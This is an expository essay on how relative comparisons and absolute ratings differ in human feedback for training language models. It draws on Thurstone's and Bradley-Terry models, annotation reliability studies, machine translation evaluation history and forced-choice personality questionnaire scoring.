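# Relative and Absolute Judgments in Aligning AI with Human Evaluations

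## What ratings and comparisons record

Developers train language models partly on people's judgments of the models' answers. These judgments can be relative or absolute. A relative judgment compares one answer with another, as in "A is better than B". An absolute judgment compares an answer with a fixed standard or scale, as in "this is acceptable" or "4 out of 5". Work on alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, has mostly used relative judgments. Psychologists designing personality tests faced the same choice decades earlier, since a questionnaire can ask people either to rate statements about themselves or to choose between them.

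Suppose a parent asks a language model how much of a common painkiller a toddler can safely take. Answer A gives a dose four times too high, and answer B gives one five times too high. An annotator, someone the developer pays to judge answers, marks A as better. Another user asks how to spell "accommodate". Both answers spell it correctly, but A adds a tip for remembering the double letters, and the annotator again marks A as better. The dataset records both comparisons as "A beats B", even though both answers were dangerous in the first and good in the second.

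The annotator was right to prefer the answer with the smaller overdose, but the entry doesn't record that no parent should receive that answer. Lambert points out in the 2026 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer in comparison data is often only better than the alternatives, not correct, and that a model can still learn from pairs in which both answers are wrong.

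### Two distinctions

Discussions of feedback often confuse the distinction between relative and absolute judgments with the distinction between ordinal and cardinal data. Ordinal data give only an order, while cardinal data also give the size of the differences. Either kind of judgment can produce either kind of data.

| | Ordinal: order only | Cardinal: order and size of differences |
|---|---|---|
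| **Relative:** one answer against another | "A is better than B" | "I would pay $5 to get A instead of B" |
| **Absolute:** one answer against a fixed point | "Acceptable", or 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 | "Getting this answer is worth $3 more to me than getting nothing" |

A relative judgment can record more than a ranking, as in the top right cell. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) collected such judgments by asking annotators how much they would pay to move from one answer to another. The amounts are cardinal if value to the annotator rises in proportion to money, an assumption Whitfill and Slocum make openly. The amounts are still relative, because five dollars could separate two terrible answers or two excellent ones.

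A rating can be a number and still be only ordinal. Whitfill and Slocum note that an answer rated 5 out of 5 is not, in any meaningful sense, five times as good as one rated 1. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had annotators rate answers from 1 to 7 and described these ratings as absolute scores with ordinal values. To train a model on them, however, they rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and minimised the squared error, which treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 6 to 7. The annotators never said that these steps were equal, though the approximation may be tolerable.

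The usual name for a row of numbered response options, "Likert scale", adds to the confusion because it covers both absolute and relative judgments. Lambert describes a common five-point version that runs from "A much better" through "tie" to "B much better". The annotator enters a single integer, as in a rating, but the judgment is relative. Such a scale falls somewhere between ordinal and cardinal because it puts the gaps in order ("much better" is a larger gap than "better") without measuring them. Researchers often discard this extra detail before training. In early work at the AI company Anthropic, annotators used an eight-point scale of this type, and the researchers then reduced each response to a win or loss for the reward model.

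The bottom right cell is the hardest to fill. Shuford, Jones and Bock (1960) came close to a pure case in *A Rational Origin Obtained by the Method of Contingent Paired Comparisons*. They used people's choices between lotteries to estimate the value of four birthday gifts, measured from the value of receiving nothing, which served as the fixed point. A choice can therefore express an absolute judgment, provided that something in the choice stays the same from one question to the next.

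### Level, size and comparability

When a rater only picks the better of two answers, the choice doesn't record how good either answer is or how much better one is than the other. It also gives no basis for comparing the size of that difference across prompts or people.

Level is whether either answer is good enough. In the painkiller case neither is, and the right response might have been to refuse to give a figure and send the parent to a pharmacist. An annotator who can only choose between A and B cannot record that both are inadequate.

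The size of an improvement matters when improving a model on one prompt makes it worse on another. Whitfill and Slocum give an example with two models and three prompts. One model avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. The other model is better on each of the remaining two prompts by 0.2 units. Counting wins favours the second model by two to one, while summing the differences favours the first by 100 to 0.4.

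Judgments must also be comparable, because even a stated difference is of little use if the unit changes from case to case. Abdi (2022), in *Ipsative Data*, imagines two people who rank three occupations in the same order, though one would love any of the three and the other dreads them all. Their rankings don't record this difference in attitude. Ratings can also fail to be comparable across raters. Abdi describes raters who agree on which piece of work is best but use the scale so differently that one gives it 10 out of 50 and the other 50 out of 50. An absolute judgment depends on the rater's standard, and if each rater has a private one, the numbers support little more than each rater's own ordering.

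A comparison doesn't record how much better one answer is or whether either is acceptable, and these gaps need different remedies. Asking raters for the dollar value of the difference records its size and, to the extent that a dollar means the same thing on every prompt, lets a developer weigh a medical improvement against a spelling tip. It still doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable. Labeling both painkiller answers "unacceptable" does show that, but it doesn't record the difference between them.

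### From choices to scores

So far the comparisons have been single events. Many comparisons together can contain more than an order, and psychologists worked out how long before anyone trained a language model. Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wanted to measure qualities such as the excellence of handwriting, for which there is no physical ruler. He supposed that each time an observer looks at a specimen, some inner process registers a degree of excellence, and that this degree fluctuates from one occasion to the next. The observer prefers whichever specimen registers higher at that moment. When two specimens are close in quality the fluctuations often reverse the order, and when they are far apart reversals are rare. The proportion of choices that go each way is therefore a clue to the distance. Thurstone's law states the relation exactly:

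S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁·d₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens on the scale, d₁ and d₂ are the standard deviations of their fluctuations, and r is the correlation between those fluctuations. x₁₂ is the observed proportion converted into standard deviations of a normal curve. It is 0 when the observer picks the first specimen half the time and about 1 when the observer picks it 84% of the time. In the simplest version of the law, which Thurstone called Case V, all specimens fluctuate equally and independently, so the square root equals 1.414 times their common standard deviation. That standard deviation is the unit of the scale. If observers prefer the first specimen 76% of the time, x₁₂ is about 0.71 and the specimens lie about one unit apart.

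The assumption of equal fluctuation affects how large a difference we infer from a given proportion of wins. In another paper of 1927, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone considered three specimens, A, B and C. The perceived excellence of B is one and a half times as variable as that of A, and the perceived excellence of C is one and a half times as variable as that of B. Observers prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time. Yet the distance from B to C is one and a half times the distance from A to B, because when perceptions vary more, it takes a larger difference to produce the same proportion of wins. Something similar could easily happen when annotators compare language models' responses. If they are less sure of their judgments on drug doses than on spelling, the same proportion of wins will represent a larger difference on the medical prompt.

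Thurstone derived the law for one observer who judges the same pair many times. Extending it to a group whose members each judge a pair once requires another assumption. He thought this assumption was safe for practical purposes unless the group is "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features. Datasets for language models pool the choices of many annotators, so applying the law to them requires the same assumption.

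Most work on language models uses a close relative of Case V that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ replaces Thurstone's normal curve and turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the spelling answers have scores of 6 and 5, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so A should win about 73 times in 100. If the painkiller answers have scores of −8 and −9, the difference is also 1, so A should win just as often. Because the formula uses only differences, choices between two answers to the same prompt cannot show how high or low the two scores are.

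Thurstone saw this limit in his own method, and he let one specimen serve as zero because "the origin of the psychological scale is arbitrary". In a 1952 lecture, *The Measurement of Value*, he described an experiment to find a zero that was not arbitrary. Several hundred people chose between single birthday presents, and between two presents together and a third one alone. Adding the same constant to the value of every present does not change predictions about choices between single presents, but it does change predictions about the mixed choices, because the pair gains the constant twice and the single present gains it once. The mixed choices therefore determine the zero, provided that the value of two presents is the sum of their separate values. Shuford and colleagues later found that their lotteries and an earlier experiment with pairs of presents led to the same zero and the same unit.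 Ordinary annotation of language models does not include questions of this kind.

The differences in a Bradley–Terry model may also not measure what a developer cares about. Whitfill and Slocum ask the reader to imagine two pairs of answers on which people choose almost unanimously. In one pair, the losing answer has an obvious spelling error, and in the other it has dangerous medical advice. The model assigns both pairs the same difference because the proportions are the same, although the stakes are very different. The proportion reflects how reliably people can tell which answer is better. Whitfill and Slocum add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair, which is too few to give a proportion. A model can only estimate the proportion from what people chose in similar pairs.

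### How comparisons train a model

The standard use of these ideas is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model writes two or more answers to a prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Training adjusts these numbers to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as "logistic regression on reward differences". Bansal and colleagues drop pairs that annotators marked as equal, since this kind of training cannot learn from them. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, because it is in effect a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores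 them in place of the annotators, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this could work at scale, though with simulated robots and Atari games instead of text. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and usually took three to five seconds to say which they preferred. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true reward. With 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a ready formula. Christiano and colleagues also shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero before using them, because their position was "underdetermined by our learning problem".

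Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Thurstone gave a similar reason in his lecture for not asking people how good a specimen was, which was that they differ so widely in their use of superlatives. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the present-day example of a rater who cannot say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can confidently pick the more accurate of two. Christiano and colleagues also ran a test without human inconsistency, in which a program supplied either the true total reward of each clip or the correct comparison. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the true rewards varied widely in scale and were hard to fit. On the Atari games, neither format won consistently. Part of the early case for comparisons was therefore that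 they were easier to fit, which would hold even for a perfect judge. None of this implies that the resulting score measures quality on a fixed scale, and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against reading a reward model's raw output that way.

### Ipsative and normative scores

Personality researchers describe the same difficulty in different terms. *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2012) distinguishes questionnaires that ask for absolute judgments, one statement at a time, from forced-choice questionnaires. A forced-choice block might list "I manage to relax easily", "I am careful over detail", "I enjoy working with others" and "I set high personal standards", and ask respondents which is most like them and which is least. Under traditional scoring, the points in every block add up to the same total, whatever the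 respondent picks.

The result is an ipsative score, which shows how a person's traits compare with one another. Raymond Cattell coined the term in 1944 from the Latin for "self". Because everyone's scores add up to the same total, they do not show how one person's traits compare with another's. A normative score places a person relative to a reference population, for instance above 84% of adults in carefulness. It does not show whether the person meets an external standard, so someone more careful than most adults may still be too careless to dispense drugs.

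Clemans (1966), in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*, suggests that psychologists nevertheless rely so heavily on normative scores because an adequate zero point is extremely difficult to establish for many psychological traits. A population to compare people with is easier to find. Developers can make the same kind of comparison for language models by ranking an answer against a thousand others to the same prompt. The answer with the smaller painkiller overdose might then rank in the top tenth if most of the others were worse.

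## How consistently people rate and compare

Developers usually collect comparisons because they expect people to make them more reliably than ratings. Researchers can test this by having people judge the same material in both formats, then measuring how closely they agree with one another or with their own judgments a few days later. Most studies correct for chance agreement, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Annotators who agree perfectly can still all be wrong, for example if they all prefer the longer answer.

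### What goes wrong in each format

Even expert raters can have very different private standards. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting score paintings from 1 to 5. Although the specialists could consult reference paintings for each score, their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. Part of that spread may come from the paintings, since each specialist judged only one of three categories. One specialist gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of cases, while another did so in 81%.

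A single rater's standards also drift. A rater who first notices a kind of mistake in the fortieth answer may have missed it in earlier ones. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contrastive ESA* that common annotation tools make this worse because they don't let annotators change earlier scores.

Researchers often correct for leniency by subtracting each rater's average from that rater's scores and dividing by the spread of those scores. This gives every rater the same average, but it doesn't correct for drift in a rater's standards over time. If one rater received worse answers than the others, the correction also erases that difference, so it works best when all raters see the same items.

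In a comparison, one person judges both answers at the same moment and by the same standard, which removes most of these problems. Comparisons become unreliable when the two answers are close in quality, as Thurstone's model predicts. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but the researchers considered the slight preferences unreliable enough to leave them out when testing their models.

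If the interface offers no tie, annotators have to pick a winner even when the choice is nearly random, and the dataset records it like any other preference. A tie option helps, but annotators disagree about when to use it. Five annotators judged 120 pairs of answers for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), and in 63% of their disagreements one person called a tie and another picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average agreement score of 0.68. Among Zhao and colleagues' specialists, some never called a tie and one did so in 25.7% of comparisons. Annotators each set their own standard for how big a difference must be to count, so comparisons have a milder form of the problem that ratings have.

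The order of the answers may matter too. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected comparisons of language models' answers for Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, perhaps because the answer they read last made a stronger impression. But when they rated the answers individually, they also rated the second higher more often (39.3% to 33.9%). Either the second answers were slightly better or order affects ratings as well.

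Finally, seeing answers side by side draws attention to their differences. If both answers leave out a dangerous drug interaction, nothing on the screen reveals the omission, and the rater may choose the one with neater bullet points. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports this kind of error in AI judges, whose comparisons amplified unimportant differences in tone and style. Lambert lists a related bias in preference data, in which the opening of an answer disproportionately influences the choice.

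### The same answers in both formats

In an early test in 2023, Bansal and colleagues collected human judgments on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Four crowd workers compared each pair, and four rated each answer. The researchers then counted the higher-rated answer in each pair as the winner. These results matched the workers' direct comparisons on only 40.6% of pairs.

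Most of the mismatch involves ties. On 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while the formats picked opposite winners on 14.2%. Thirteen workers did the ratings and a different thirteen did the comparisons, so the mismatch includes ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues measured that disagreement for comparisons by checking one worker against the majority of three others. They gave half credit when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, agreement between the two formats works out at about 63%. Workers may have been pooled differently for the two figures, so this is a rough check, but it gives little reason to think that changing the format caused more disagreement than changing the people.

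Bansal and colleagues suspected a real difference in what people value, with raters favouring dense answers and people who compare favouring accurate ones. But in one example from their paper, the workers who compared two answers chose the denser one, and those who rated them marked it down for its density.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, the same annotators rated each of two answers and then chose between them on a six-step preference scale, with no option for a tie between two good answers. The difference between an annotator group's helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with its preference. Part of this correlation must come from the procedure, since an annotator who has just rated one answer 4 and the other 2 is unlikely to choose the lower-rated one.

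The ratings come from an earlier release, which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe in *HelpSteer2*. About 1,000 annotators worked on it, with at least three for each answer. Before cleaning, agreement was almost the same for helpfulness ratings (0.465) and comparisons (0.489). After cleaning, it was 0.791 for ratings and 0.878 for comparisons. Cleaning the ratings included clearer guidelines, extra reviews and the removal of about half of all annotations. Cleaning the comparisons included dropping the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero. People find it hardest to agree on those pairs, so part of the comparisons' final advantage comes from leaving them out.

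Comparisons revealed differences that the ratings missed. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is coarse, so many pairs of unequal answers get the same rating.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of data, starting from the same language model. They tested them on RewardBench, where each item pairs a better answer with a worse one and the reward model should give the better answer the higher score. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. Training on comparisons gave 91.5 when it used only the winner of each pair, and 92.7 when it gave more weight to strong preferences. Training on ratings first and then on weighted comparisons gave 93.7. The choice between ratings and comparisons therefore mattered less than whether training used the strength of the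 preferences. But RewardBench consists entirely of comparisons, so it doesn't test whether a reward model scores each answer at the right level.

Bansal and colleagues also tested the effect on trained reward models, using labels from the AI model GPT-3.5 because they had too few human labels. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, and people judged the picks against answers from a reference model. When people compared answers, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the ratings-trained one. That difference is too small to mean much, but the comparison-trained model no longer had a clear lead. A developer who both trains and evaluates with comparisons may overestimate the benefit.

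Zhao and colleagues' study of paintings has a cleaner design. The same experts rated and then compared the same 150 paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, with a two-day rest in between. The experts' rankings were more similar when based on comparisons (0.795) than on ratings (0.697). But each expert's comparison ranking drew on 612 pairs of paintings, while the rating ranking drew on only 50 scores, and more evidence makes a ranking more stable even if the individual judgments are no better. Zhao and colleagues therefore converted the ratings into comparisons of the same 612 pairs. Agreement was still higher for the direct comparisons, at 0.373 against 0.306. Because all the experts rated first, familiarity with the paintings may have helped the comparisons a little.

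Comparing took 108 hours of expert time in total, while rating took about 7, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of items. Fifty paintings make 1,225 pairs, and Zhao and colleagues used only half of them. With an equal budget, a developer could hire many more raters and average their scores, and the study doesn't show that comparisons would still have the advantage.

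When researchers pool enough judgments, direct scores and comparisons tend to produce similar rankings. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), experts' direct scores for a set of texts correlated at 0.85 with Bradley–Terry scores from other people's comparisons of the same texts.

### Two decades of judging translations

Machine translation has the longest record of changing evaluation formats. Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has people judge the output of many competing systems. In its early years, annotators scored translations on five-point scales for fluency and for how well they kept the meaning. In 2007 the organisers compared these scales with ranking, found that annotators agreed more when they ranked, and made ranking the main format.

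Ranking had costs of its own. A system that happened to meet only strong competitors looked worse than it was, and repairing this required a statistical model whose scores are hard to interpret. Agreement also proved disappointing. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) reported that it was low even when the same judge saw the same pair of translations twice. And a ranking within one year's campaign cannot show whether this year's systems are better than last year's. Graham and three co-authors put that question in the title of a 2014 paper, *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*

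From 2017 the campaign relied on direct assessment, in which an annotator scores one translation from 0 to 100. Crowd workers could do this cheaply, and averaging many scores reduced the noise. But as systems improved, the remaining errors became harder for crowd workers to spot. According to work cited in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), poor human evaluation led to false claims that machines had matched human translators. The paper also reports that some automatic metrics outperformed the crowd workers whose judgments were supposed to be the reference.

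That paper's alternative had professional translators mark errors. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a translator highlights each error and gives it a category and a severity, and a fixed formula turns the marks into a score. The translator judges whether a phrase is wrong and how badly, without having to decide what 70 out of 100 means. MQM requires experts and a lot of time. In 2022 and 2023, the main campaign tried a compromise, a 0–100 score with descriptions for points on the scale. It then adopted Error Span Annotation (ESA). *Beyond Prompts* (2026) explains that ESA drops the error categories and uses the highlighted errors to guide a final score from 0 to 100.

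*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared the campaign's annotations with those of highly skilled translators who followed a more demanding procedure. The campaign's annotators found only 21% of the errors that these translators found, while the translators found 90% of the errors that the campaign's annotators had marked. An absolute score based on a clear rule can still be too high if the annotator overlooks most of the errors.

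People see both answers at once when they compare, but usually only one when they rate, so most studies change both the task and the number of answers shown. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, separated the two. The same three translators judged each item in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and picking the better of two. The researchers measured how much the translators agreed on which translation was better.

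| Agreement | Marking errors, one at a time | Marking errors, side by side | Picking the better, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

All the figures are low, partly because Song and colleagues chose systems of similar quality. Picking the better translation was barely more consistent than marking errors one translation at a time. Consistency improved most when translators still marked errors but could see both translations. They were also much more likely to treat an error that appeared in both the same way. For Chinese to English, the share of matching marks rose from 27% to 67%. In these data, much of the benefit that people credit to comparison comes from seeing the alternatives, which annotators can do while still making absolute judgments. Picking the better translation cost about a third less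 than MQM.

Zouhar and colleagues built their method, contrastive ESA, on the same idea. Professional translators saw up to four Japanese translations of an English text together, marked the errors in each, and scored each one on a scale with written anchors, where 45 to 60, for instance, means usable only after substantial revision. Showing three translations per screen instead of one cut the time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. The average gap between two annotators' scores fell from 20.0 to 17.0 points, but the gap between one annotator's repeated scores rose slightly, from 9.7 to 10.5. Annotators also marked fewer errors per passage, 1.5 instead of 1.9, which fits poorly with the claim that a side-by-side view helps people find mistakes.

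WMT (2026) planned to switch to contrastive human evaluation for its 2026 campaign, and the parallel WMT task for automatic metrics uses contrastive ESA scores as its reference. Annotators see several translations at once, as they did when WMT used rankings, but now they score each one on a fixed scale.

### Seeing one answer or several

Seeing options side by side can also change which one people prefer. The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed this in a 1996 paper, which Zouhar and colleagues cite in support of their method. In one experiment, he asked people how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one, while people who saw both offered more for the larger one. People can judge a torn cover on its own,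 but few know whether 10,000 entries is a small number for a music dictionary until they see one with 20,000.

Hsee called the first condition separate evaluation and the second joint evaluation. Comparisons of two answers are always joint, but ratings can be either, and many studies don't clearly separate the two. Annotators for HelpSteer2 rated the two answers to a prompt one after the other, because Wang and colleagues had found that this gave better calibrated scores. The close match between ratings and preferences in that dataset is therefore weak evidence of how people would rate an answer without seeing the other one.

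Joint evaluation may also shift the level of the scores. Zouhar and colleagues found that showing a stronger translation on the same screen lowered a translation's score by only about half a point, and they judged such effects negligible for ranking systems. But all nine machine systems and the one human source scored higher when annotators saw three translations at once than when they saw one, and the average rose from about 73 to 77. Some of this increase may be due to which documents annotators saw in each condition. A uniform shift of four points would not change a ranking, but it could raise a translation above a pass mark.

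Most people who ask a language model a question see one answer, so they are in Hsee's separate condition. If a developer wants to predict how satisfied users will be, ratings of single answers match the users' situation better than comparisons do. But satisfaction is an incomplete guide to quality. The buyer who sees only the intact dictionary is happy with it, even though it has half as many entries as the other one. Joint evaluation can reveal a weakness that matters to users but that they would never notice, though it can also lead raters to give weight to a slightly warmer closing sentence that no user would miss. Which condition is better depends on whether the difference it brings out would affect someone who never sees the alternative.

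In the painkiller example, a parent who reads only the answer with four times the safe dose can't see the mistake, and an annotator who rates that answer alone may also miss it unless they look up the dose. An annotator who compares it with a correct answer would at least notice that the two doses differ and have a reason to check, but it looks cautious when compared with the answer that gives five times the safe dose.

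## How forced choice loses a person's absolute level and how models recover it

Suppose two people, Ruth and Ben, fill in a forced-choice questionnaire that measures three traits. Their true levels, in standard deviations above or below the average adult, are as follows.

| | Carefulness | Sociability | Calmness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Ben | −1.0 | −1.5 | −2.0 |

Each block contains one statement per trait, such as "I am careful over detail", "I enjoy working with others" and "I manage to relax easily". Ruth and Ben rank the three from most to least like themselves. They are three standard deviations apart on every trait, but both are more careful than sociable and more sociable than calm, by the same amounts. If the statements reflect all three traits equally well and both people answer honestly, they will give the same ranking in every block. Ben puts carefulness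 first even though about 84% of adults are more careful than he is, because the other two statements describe him even less well.

### What the constant total does to the scores

Traditional scoring gives a statement two points for first place, one for second and none for last, so every block adds three points to a person's total. After 20 blocks, Ruth and Ben each have 40 points for carefulness, 20 for sociability and none for calmness. Everyone else who took the test also has a total of 60, so nobody can score high or low on everything. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares repeat an example from 1970 in which a group of scientists gets a low average score for aesthetic interests only because their theoretical interests are so strong, even though they may care about art as much as anyone else does.

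The constant total also distorts how the traits appear to be related. Suppose a questionnaire has k scores, each with variance s², and let C be the average covariance between two different scores. The sum of the scores is the same for everyone, so its variance is zero:

0 = k·s² + k(k − 1)·C

Solving for C gives −s²/(k − 1), and dividing by s² turns this into the average correlation:

average correlation = −1/(k − 1)

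With three traits the average correlation must be −0.5, and with five it must be −0.25. If careful people also tend to be calm and sociable, the scores won't show this and may even suggest the opposite. Because the total never varies, it also has zero covariance with anything outside the test, such as job performance, so the covariances of the separate scores with job performance must add up to zero. Even if all three traits help people do the job, at least one will look harmful or all of them will look irrelevant.

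Standard reliability checks also work poorly on forced-choice tests, because they are designed for tests where a careful person scores high on every carefulness statement. In a forced-choice test, the same person may rank one carefulness statement first and another last, depending on the other statements in the block, and this lowers the measured consistency.

One old remedy for this loss is to measure many traits. Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020) explain the reasoning in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* A person might be extremely high on one trait and only slightly lower on another. If the test measures just these two, the person rejects every statement for the second trait and gets the lowest possible score on it. If it measures 30, the person also compares the second trait's statements with statements for weaker traits,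 and chooses the second trait's. Few people are high on 30 unrelated traits, so most people's average across them is close to zero, and the scoring loses little by removing it.

This works much less well when the traits are correlated. Schulte and colleagues cite an earlier simulation that subtracted each person's own average from their scores. The adjusted scores correlated with the originals at 0.96 for 12 unrelated traits and 0.98 for 30. When the traits correlated with one another at 0.3, the figures were only 0.81 and 0.82. Adding more traits with that correlation cannot raise the figure above √(1 − 0.3), or about 0.84, because subtracting the average also removes whatever the traits have in common.

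### Unequal weights

Counting points treats first place in a block as if it were a high rating. The Thurstonian item response model starts instead from how people choose. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares introduced it in *Item response modeling of forced-choice questionnaires* (2011), building on Thurstone's law. Item response models in general explain a person's answers by hidden trait levels and by properties of the questions. This one gives each statement a hidden utility, which is how well the statement seems to the respondent to describe them:

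u = λη + ε

Here η is the person's level on the trait, λ is the loading, or how strongly the statement reflects that trait, and ε is noise from everything else that affects how well the statement fits. "I am careful over detail" might have a loading of 0.8. "I prefer to work alone" might have a loading of −0.8 on sociability, since less sociable people are more likely to agree with it.

The person chooses statement 1 if u₁ − u₂ is positive. If the noise follows a normal curve, the probability of that choice is

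P(1 over 2) = Φ((λ₁η₁ − λ₂η₂ − γ) / √(ψ₁² + ψ₂²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function, and γ accounts for one statement being more popular than the other overall. The noise variances are ψ₁² and ψ₂², each equal to 1 − λ² when the utilities have a variance of 1. *Item Response Models for Forced-Choice Questionnaires* (Brown, 2016) shows that assuming a slightly different noise distribution replaces Φ with the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model.

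Now raise both of the person's traits by the same amount, c. The expected difference in utility becomes

λ₁(η₁ + c) − λ₂(η₂ + c) = (λ₁η₁ − λ₂η₂) + (λ₁ − λ₂)c

The person's level affects only the last term of the formula. Ruth is 3 higher than Ben on every trait, so it gives the effect of swapping one person for the other. The table shows how often each would choose a carefulness statement over a sociability statement if the two statements were equally popular overall.

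| Loadings (carefulness, sociability) | Change in expected difference | Ruth chooses carefulness | Ben chooses carefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 | 68% | 68% |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.2c | 76% | 54% |
| 0.8 and −0.8 | 1.6c | over 99% | 1% |

When the two statements in a pair have equal loadings, the levels cancel, so no number of such pairs can distinguish Ruth from Ben. The same cancellation affects reward models, because the Bradley–Terry formula gives both scores equal weight. With loadings of 0.8 and 0.6, a higher level raises the first utility more than the second, so the choices partly reflect that level. With opposite keying, the level pushes the two utilities in opposite directions, so Ruth says she is careful and Ben says he prefers to work alone.

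One pair isn't enough, because Ruth's 76% could also mean that she has average sociability and fairly high carefulness. A second pair with the loadings swapped removes this ambiguity. If a is carefulness and b is sociability, the expected differences for the two pairs are 0.8a − 0.6b and 0.6a − 0.8b. Adding them gives 1.4(a − b), which depends only on the gap between the traits, and subtracting the second from the first gives 0.2(a + b), which depends only on their overall level. The sum is 0.7 for both Ruth and Ben, but the subtraction gives 0.7 for Ruth and −0.5 for Ben. Respondents reveal only which statement they chose, so the model has to estimate these differences from many choices.

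### What the recovered level means

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares describe such models as recovering "absolute trait standings". In their field this means normative scores, which compare a person with a population, not with an external standard. To fit the model, researchers have to fix the average and spread of each trait, and they normally set the population average to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. Ruth's 2.0 for carefulness then means she is two standard deviations above the average of the people the model describes. If the publisher fits the model to pharmacists instead, her score might fall to 0.5 even though Ruth hasn't changed.

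A small error in the loadings can also badly distort a person's estimated level while leaving their profile intact. Researchers estimate the loadings from a large sample and assume they hold for everyone. Suppose that for some respondents the true loadings in the two pairs above are 0.75 and 0.65 instead of 0.8 and 0.6. Subtracting the expected differences now gives 0.1(a + b), but the model still divides by 0.2, so its estimate is half of these people's true level. The estimated gap between their traits is still exactly right, because both sets of loadings add up to 1.4.

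The model also assumes that a statement fits a person better and better (or worse and worse) as their trait level rises. Brown gives a counterexample, "My attention to detail is about average", which best fits people in the middle. Other forced-choice models can handle such statements, but they make their own assumptions.

### How much of the level comes back

Researchers can't directly observe a real person's true trait level, so Schulte and colleagues tested the model on simulated people. They assigned each one known trait levels, generated choices using the model's rules, and checked how close the estimated levels came to the true ones. Real people don't follow those rules exactly, so these results are a best case.

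The simulation covered 384 combinations of conditions. The tests measured 5 to 30 traits, with three statements per block, and the samples ranged from 100 to 1,000 people. Either all the statements had positive loadings or half had negative ones. The loadings were either high (0.65 to 0.95, as in earlier simulations) or realistic, averaging 0.5. The realistic figure came from the German version of the NEO-PI-R, a widely used personality questionnaire.

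The size of the loadings had the strongest effect on reliability, which Schulte and colleagues defined as the squared correlation between true and estimated levels. With high loadings, the model's reliability was 0.8 or more if half the statements had negative loadings, or if all were positive and the test measured at least ten traits. With realistic loadings it stayed below 0.8, which they consider too low for important decisions about individuals. Samples larger than about 300 made little difference. The model was usually more reliable than counting points, but never by more than 0.1.

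The typical error was still 0.46 standard deviations in the most favourable case that Schulte and colleagues examined with realistic loadings and only positive statements, which had 30 traits and 1,000 people. For a person of average carefulness, the 95% range would run from 0.90 standard deviations below average to 0.90 above it, which includes 63% of the population. With traditional scoring, the typical error was 0.67.

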